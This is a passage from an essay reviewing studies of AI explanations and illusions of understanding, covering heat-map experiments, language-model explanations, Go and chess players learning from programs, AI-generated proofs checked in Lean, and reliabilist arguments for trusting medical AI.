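A fall in ratings is again only indirect evidence. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings with what they could do, and varied how accurate the explanations were. The 200 participants sorted wavy lines into two classes as they thought an AI system would. The system was simulated and followed a simple rule. Somewhere on each line the researchers had added either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the explanation to know where to look.

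The explanation was a heat map that highlighted part of the line. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the stretch that mattered. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, finding out each time what the AI had decided, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without being told the answers. Guessing would give 50% correct. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

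| Overlap with the part that mattered | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

As the highlights became less accurate, people's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their performance did. With fully accurate highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37% (about 18 people) still agreed, although only two people in the group could describe the rule and the group's predictions were hardly better than guesses.

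Accuracy made a clear difference only between 85% and 70% overlap. Predictions got worse across that range but no worse below it, and the difference between 100% and 85% could have been chance. This experiment gives little reason to assume that users would better understand an explanation method that represents the model slightly more faithfully, though developers often compare methods by such small differences.

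Even perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. The highlights showed where to look but not what to look for, and some participants apparently considered only the colours. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Of the 23 successful people, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two gave no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words.

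Trout would probably have expected the last result. When the highlights were fully accurate, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 on the five questions. When the highlights were less accurate, the correlations were mostly close to zero. Baer and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the relationship was weak even in the best case. Among people who predicted poorly despite perfect highlights, ratings were almost unrelated to performance, so the people who most needed to know that they didn't understand the system couldn't tell.

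### When added text raises the ratings

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI*, studied whether a language model could make such explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven charts from explanation tools, including a heat map on a photograph of a circuit board and a plot of feature attributions. Participants saw each chart twice, once without text and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained what the chart showed and how to read it. Each time, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

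The average rating was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's predictions also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding went up for all seven charts, with the largest increases for the two that people had found hardest. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

But the experiment didn't test anyone's actual understanding. Nobody had to predict what a model would do, spot a mistake or answer a question about a chart. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the charts or only given them an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks in high-stakes settings.

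Some of the texts contained useful help. The one about the circuit board explained that yellow marked the areas that had most influenced the model, and warned that the heat map couldn't show the type of defect. But it ended by saying that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the tool, but it could reassure readers without teaching them anything about how the model works. The researchers had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include this kind of information.

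Although the texts had six parts, people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included one, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or they may have skimmed it. Everyone also saw both versions, so they could probably guess which one the researchers expected them to rate higher.

People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. The texts may have taught these beginners to read the charts, or beginners may have been easier to impress. Asking participants a few questions about each chart would have helped to tell which.

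### Learning the wrong lesson

Besides learning less than they think, people could learn something false from an explanation. Suppose the monitoring system correctly recommends stopping a pump that is cavitating, but the explanation it gives is a worn bearing. The engineer stops the pump, and everything seems to have gone well. The next time a pump makes that gravelly noise, the engineer may replace the bearing instead of correcting the inlet pressure.

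Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what happens when AI advice is right but the explanation is wrong. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers had it justify the correct style with features of the other styles, avoiding errors that people could spot just by looking at the building.

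Afterwards, everyone described the three styles in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders. The last column gives the average grade out of 100.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Change since the first test | Grade for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | −3 points | 57 |
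| AI's answer | 88% | 65% | +14 points | 62 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +14 points | 60 |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86% | 63% | +11 points | 55 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone. Their results support this only weakly. On the final test, people who had read wrong explanations scored nine points lower than people who had read correct ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), and much of it was there from the start. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives starting scores of about 59% for the group with correct explanations and about 52% for the group with wrong ones. Their improvements differed by only 2.5 points, about a seventh of a question on a six-question test.

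All the groups that had AI help improved, probably because people learned just from seeing the right name beside each of twelve buildings. People who saw only the answers improved as much as people who also saw correct explanations.

The descriptions give somewhat better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers (*p* = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly worse than the other two groups. Some of them seem to have picked up false ideas about what defines a style, even though they could name it about as well as before. These ideas might not matter for typical buildings, the only kind tested, but could mislead someone looking at an unusual one.

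Participants showed little sign of noticing anything wrong. Their average trust in the AI was 47 out of 100 with wrong explanations and 49 with correct ones. They could click a button to read an accurate description of each style while they worked, which may have reduced the harm, but an operator who has only the system's explanation lacks that protection.

### Fluent explanations from language models

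Language models can easily give wrong reasons for a right answer, because they can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Sarkar (2024) proposes calling a language model's accounts of its own output "exoplanations", to signal that they come from outside the process that produced the output. Sarkar thinks they can still be valuable for getting people to think critically.

People may take the length of an explanation as a sign of its quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. People's judgments were more accurate when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence. The language models that judged explanations in the fault-finding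 trial also preferred longer ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in answers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on what people do with fluent explanations in real work. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a competition for ideas in global health, run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

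*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from a more recent version of the paper. Recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions only when they came without reasons, although evaluators followed recommendations with reasons more often. Evaluators were especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including when an independent panel of experts thought the idea should go forward. The researchers' analysis suggests that evaluators were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

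Only 72 of the 228 evaluators were experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, although Wright describes the evaluators as experienced. The experiment also treated the expert panel's opinion as the right answer, but experts can be wrong about which new ideas will succeed. And people can follow advice without feeling that they understand it. The researchers suggest that the written reasons created an illusion of explanatory depth, which is plausible, but evaluators might also have deferred to the text because it was quicker than reading the whole entry. The result fits the broader finding that explanations can increase overreliance.

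If written reasons replace checking, giving people evidence they can check may help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right. Participants in every condition could open the evidence behind the verdict, and they consistently used it to check what the AI had told them.

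People opened the evidence less often when they also had an explanation in ordinary prose, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. They even tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had hidden where the evidence came from. This is encouraging because it shows that people don't just accept whatever they read. The result also fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful when it helps people verify the answer.

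But people can return to the evidence for this reason only if they notice something is wrong. The false explanations of architectural styles contained no errors that readers could see in the picture, and people trusted the AI about as much as when the explanations were true. An engineer who reads a fluent but wrong explanation of cavitation may likewise see no reason to check the pump's pressure records. It would probably be safer to show the engineer the records before the explanation.

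### Could scientists produce more and understand less?

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. It argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate their understanding just as other people do, even though explaining things is their job.

AI could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI system. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when it comes from a source they regard as an authority. A biologist whose AI assistant answers every question about protein folding could come to feel like an expert on it without being able to answer those questions alone.

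The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett extended this worry to science as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024). They argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more but understand less. Scientists might mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding. Researchers across a field might drift towards questions that AI tools handle well, yet believe they are exploring every possible question. Scientists might also treat an AI system as neutral, although its data and design reflect its makers' choices.

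This is a warning about what could happen, not a measurement. The zip experiments don't show that scientists with AI will understand less than scientists without it, who also have illusions of understanding. Researchers could test this by comparing similar groups of scientists with and without AI tools, and asking both groups to predict the results of new experiments without help.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) responds to the general charge that scientists suffer from such illusions. Heck argues that an incomplete explanation isn't by itself a sign of an illusion, because the world is too complex for any explanation to be complete. Scientists who treat every explanation as provisional and try to prove it wrong will be aware of how much they don't know. To help them do this, Heck recommends preregistration, in which scientists publish their predictions and planned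 analysis before collecting data, and formal modelling, which forces them to state a theory precisely enough to see what it implies.

Preregistration is a good remedy for hindsight bias, since people who have written down a wrong prediction can't easily tell themselves that they knew the answer all along. It is a weaker reply to Messeri and Crockett, because a laboratory could preregister a neural network's predictions and find that they all come true, even though nobody there knows why. The test would show that the network's predictions were accurate. To learn whether the scientists also understood the phenomenon, someone would have to ask them for their own predictions before they saw the network's.

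## Can people learn something new from systems that outperform them?

Professional Go players are forbidden to consult a program during a match, so their games show how well they play without AI. Records of these games go back decades, and researchers can use them to check whether players' decisions improved after programs became better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four of five games against the former world champion Lee Sedol, who had expected to win them all.

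### Seventy-one years of Go moves

In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to judge the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's decision, with win rates in per cent, is

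100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the decision scores 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game where this happens at move 10 scores 50, and one where it happens at move 15 scores 45.

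Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling, as expected when the database fills up, but it jumped at the same time. The new moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, the move that first departed from the record was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had also improved.

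A program did the scoring, so a player who merely copied programs would also have scored better.

### Did players memorise moves or grasp principles?

Shin and colleagues tried several ways of ruling out memorisation. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game on record, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move that the program wouldn't have made, which would have interrupted any sequence they had learned by heart.

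The same was true of novelty. The researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying new sequences from programs, many of their "new" moves would then have counted as old, but the results hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only recited long sequences, but they don't rule out something between recitation and understanding. A board can be new as a whole but have a familiar corner, and Go players have always memorised standard sequences for the corners. A player could also adopt a rule of thumb from a program without knowing why it works, as the pump employee did with the two thresholds. The rule would improve many moves that the program wouldn't have chosen.

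*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found some signs of copying. The study covered 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves of each game. Before February 2017, when a program better than the best humans first became available to the public, players' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. The gap then shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%.

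Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often. Choi and colleagues had no group of players without access to the programs, so they compared players under 27 with older ones, who probably used the programs less. The share of moves that matched the program's top-ranked move rose by 3.1 percentage points more among the younger players, but the share that matched any of its top five rose by only 1.8 points more. Since the top-ranked move is also one of the top five, some of the younger players' extra matches must have come from playing it instead of a move ranked second to fifth. They seem to have learned particular moves more than what makes a move good, at least in the opening, where memorising is easiest.

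Whatever the young players learned helped them win more often against older players, raising their success rate from 53.1% to 58.5%. This result is important evidence because it doesn't depend on a program's evaluation of their moves.

The improvement was largest in the opening and shrank as the researchers included later moves. If players had learned very general principles, they might have played the middle game better too. But the middle game depends more on calculation, and players may have understood the new ideas without being able to calculate any faster. The records can't show whether players learned such principles, because nobody asked them what they would do if, for example, the board were smaller.

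### AlphaGo's moves and Leela Zero's analysis

At first, professionals could see only AlphaGo's moves. They could replay its games and argue about the purpose of a strange move, but they couldn't use it to analyze positions of their own. In October 2017, a free program called Leela Zero made this possible. For any position, it displayed several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted sequence of moves that would follow.

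Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to find out which had helped players. They compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with a Go program's moves. The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, then fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, though only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

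South Korea requires its men to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Players in the service had little access to the programs, and their decisions did not improve in the same way. They also played in tournaments at most once a month, so lack of practice could explain part of the difference, and any improvement would be harder to detect with fewer games.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. This is the most direct evidence from Go that an explanation can teach experts something, but "reasoning" overstates what players saw. They saw a win probability and an expected sequence of moves, which don't explain why a move is good. Unlike with AlphaGo, players could also try thousands of their own positions in Leela Zero and get an immediate evaluation of each. They may have learned as much from this outcome feedback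 as from seeing the analysis. More time to study AlphaGo's games could also have helped.

Practice against a computer doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than the professionals.

Players who learn from the programs' percentages could also become better than their teachers but less able to explain their play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that players used to replay a game together and discuss which moves were mistakes, and that the programs had made such discussion "almost meaningless". Players put their reasons into words in those discussions.

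### Finding a chess concept inside AlphaZero

The Go players had to guess which ideas were behind a program's moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the ideas inside the program and then tried to teach them to people. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

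The network represents each chess position as a list of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in one late layer. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, written as another list, **v**, of the same length. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a position with the list **z**, they multiplied the matching entries of the two lists and added the results, written **v** · **z**.

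They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position the search had settled on one line of play and rejected others. If AlphaZero chose its line because of some concept, that concept should be more present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. The researchers therefore looked for the **v** that solves

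minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where **z**ₜ⁺ comes from the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ from a rejected one. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in **v**, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides.) Some plans work by preventing something, and for these the inequality is reversed.

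Suppose each list had only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) for the chosen line and (3, 2, 4) for the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) could be the concept because it gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected one, 5 versus 3, but (0, 0, 1) couldn't be, because it gives them 1 and 4.

Schut and colleagues checked the method on ideas that chess players already have names for. When they shifted AlphaZero's internal activations in the direction of such an idea, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the directions influence how AlphaZero plays rather than merely correlate with its choices.

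The search produced many directions, many of them useless outside a single position. The researchers first tested whether the concept each direction represented could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions showing the concept, trained one copy on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They trained a second copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. A concept passed only if the copy trained on its positions learned more. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

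The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. From each set they extracted a collection of basic directions, and tried to rebuild **v** by adding these together in suitable amounts:

novelty = error when rebuilding **v** from human games − error when rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, no matter how many basis vectors they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

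"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. A concept can pass the filter because its parts rarely appear together in human games, even if grandmasters know each one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles alone. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some continuations it calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

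Schut and colleagues published the scores as percentages, without naming the players. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 points |
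| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 points |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's gain is a single puzzle.

One of the more successful lessons included a position in which AlphaZero's line was to move a bishop to g5, where a black pawn would attack it, and then retreat it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 would help White to attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

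Another lesson, on giving up material in exchange for space, failed. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

Solving eleven more puzzles out of 52 is probably more than luck, but only if the second set was as hard as the first, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test could have settled this. The researchers ran this comparison for the student program but not for people. Without it, they can't rule out that the players simply learned that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, odd-looking moves and guessed accordingly. However, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so they may have noticed more than their scores show.

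The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves without any verbal explanation and had to work out what the examples had in common. Good chess players are used to learning this way, and Schut and colleagues relied on that skill because they had no words for the new concepts. They could describe the bishop concept only loosely, as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, which is already familiar advice to club players. The grandmasters may have acquired something like the mechanic's ability to recognize cavitation by ear. That is a real gain, but it would be hard for them to teach to someone without their experience.

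### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof seems to avoid this problem because it gives reasons for its conclusion. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and follows each step has to accept the conclusion. In October 2026, mathematicians received far more proofs than they could read when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) noted that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, but that the solved problems included some of the best known in computer science.

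About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step once someone has written it in a formal language. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, readers still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number that is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In OpenAI's release, 290 results had code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

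A person has to understand what a theorem says for a checked proof to be useful, but doesn't have to understand why the theorem is true. Sometimes nobody could learn why from the formal proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and checking it for the Xena post required a machine with 96 processor cores.

People can also check a proof without understanding why it works. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

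### What proofs are for

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought Sipser's question was the important one. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. He mentioned the 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought people were uneasy about it more because they wanted a proof they could understand than because they doubted the theorem.

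Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought they left because his papers gave newcomers little help and he had left them too little reason to join in, not because he had exhausted the subject. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others the background and ways of thinking they would need. An AI system that settles hundreds of problems at once could drive mathematicians out of many fields in the same way.

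By Thurston's standard, the October release had achieved little until people began to understand the proofs. Fortnow first judged it by a different standard. If the proofs held up, he wrote the next day, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours "than in the previous three decades combined". That seems right if progress means knowing which statements are true. Such knowledge is valuable even without the reasons, since a researcher who learns that a conjecture is false, for example, can stop trying to prove it.

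Fortnow also doubts that human mathematics was ever as well understood as critics of the new papers imply. Early versions of important proofs have often been hard to read, and he admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones and trusted their authors and other readers. Many mathematicians could say the same. But in those cases the author could usually explain the idea to someone, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can see how its model found most of its proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

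Other mathematicians expect people to understand the proofs eventually. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted a writer who found most of the papers hard to read even for experts, but predicted that people would in time produce enlightening versions. AI may help with this too. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does, and recommends asking an AI system for help when stuck on a step. A reader who does this will need to check that they understand the proof, because it can feel clear even when they don't.

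In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are also generally optimistic about AI, but they object to calls to translate all of mathematics into formal code as fast as possible. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, while a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

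A result from later in October shows how quickly people can sometimes catch up. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". Trying all the possibilities takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so no method could do fundamentally better.

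OpenAI's model refuted this with a proof that Lean has checked, and Anthropic released its own refutation. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main part of the new algorithm's running time is

2 to the power of *O*(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

where the *O* allows for a constant factor. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and still ½ when *n* has 78 digits. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to speed up any real calculation, and most of its value lies in what it can teach people.

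Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow advises anyone who wants to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's version. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

People also began to find consequences and limits of the result, which is a better sign of understanding than having checked every line. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that it gives a faster way to simulate a certain kind of theoretical computer. Fortnow explained why the algorithm doesn't help with many other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. These problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the new method loses its advantage.

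They will need that understanding, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Now that the hypothesis has failed, those problems may still be hard, but specialists have to find out which of the conclusions they can support another way.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was famous, and several experts set aside other work to study its refutation. OpenAI will also work with three complexity theorists on the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Many of the 372 problems in the earlier release don't attract this kind of attention, and it may take much longer for someone to work out the ideas behind their proofs.

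## If the advice is reliable, does the operator need to understand it?

A mathematician can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked without knowing why it is true, and an operator might treat good advice the same way. If the monitoring system were right about 99 pumps in every 100, a factory's managers could reasonably ask why their engineers should spend time learning about cavitation. Several philosophers have defended relying on advice in this way in medicine, where mistakes do far more harm.

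### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI are holding it to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps without showing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

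London also thinks trusting explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much of the breast as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could give every patient this clear and plausible reason for the operation, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong and that the operation was more drastic than it needed to be.

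He therefore wants hospitals to put accuracy first, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90, choosing the readable one leaves five more people undiagnosed. But this argument applies only when the opaque system is meaningfully more accurate, and Rudin says it often isn't when the data comes in tables. Buijsman (2026) adds in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

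London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. A good score would not justify trusting the system with other tasks. On this view, hospitals could have used the pneumonia model only to predict deaths under the usual care. That seems right, though it took medical knowledge to see that the model needed this limit.

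### Other ways to get what explanations are for

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach without it. Buijsman describes how she deals with three of these goals.

Someone who wants a justification for believing an output can get it from the system's track record. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination can compare the system's results for different groups. For instance, a bank could check whether its loan system refuses more women than men with similar finances, without looking inside the system. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough for someone who has to reconcile the output with their own judgement.

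An account of how a network reached its output may also be the wrong kind of explanation. Krishnan, quoted in Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021), compares it to asking people why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. Such an account could be accurate and still give no reason to believe the answer.

Her reply about reconciling judgements is the weakest of the three. Buijsman objects that feature attributions already tell people what the system considered, yet they have done little to improve decisions. Suppose the system recommends leaving a hot-water pump running and the engineer disagrees. Learning that the system never measured the water's temperature would give the engineer a good reason to overrule it, but learning that it did would still leave the engineer not knowing who is right.

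### When a good record justifies trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Hospital staff could trust a chemotherapy dose, for example, because the system that calculated it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

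A run of correct results could be luck, so Durán and Jongsma look for four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

- Its developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Similar systems have a history of success, or of failures that people have learned from.
- Experts in the subject have judged it sound.

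The last of these excludes some systems that score well. Buijsman's example is a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might pass an accuracy test, but experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. So even reliabilists need somebody to understand the domain, though it doesn't have to be the operator.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second one too. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it applies less to a short list of rules that a person can check by hand.

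They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Even if all the doctors trust the system, they still have to weigh overtreatment against undertreatment, which requires understanding sepsis and antibiotics but not the algorithm.

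### A diagnostic system and a hurricane model

Recent systems have strengthened the reliabilists' case. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

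If the physicians' mistakes on the hard cases were unrelated to the system's, only the system would be right in about 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician in about 6% (0.17 × 0.36). The system would therefore be right in nearly nine out of ten cases where exactly one of them was right. A physician who often overruled the system would need to be very good at choosing when to do so.

However, the physicians were generalists. Park Jeong-min (2026), on the Korean news site inews24, cites TechCrunch as saying that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital. By Durán and Jongsma's standards, the system has performed impressively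 in validation but doesn't yet have a history of successful use.

Weather forecasters have more experience relying on an opaque model. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025, and one of its division chiefs now ranks Google DeepMind's model among the best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

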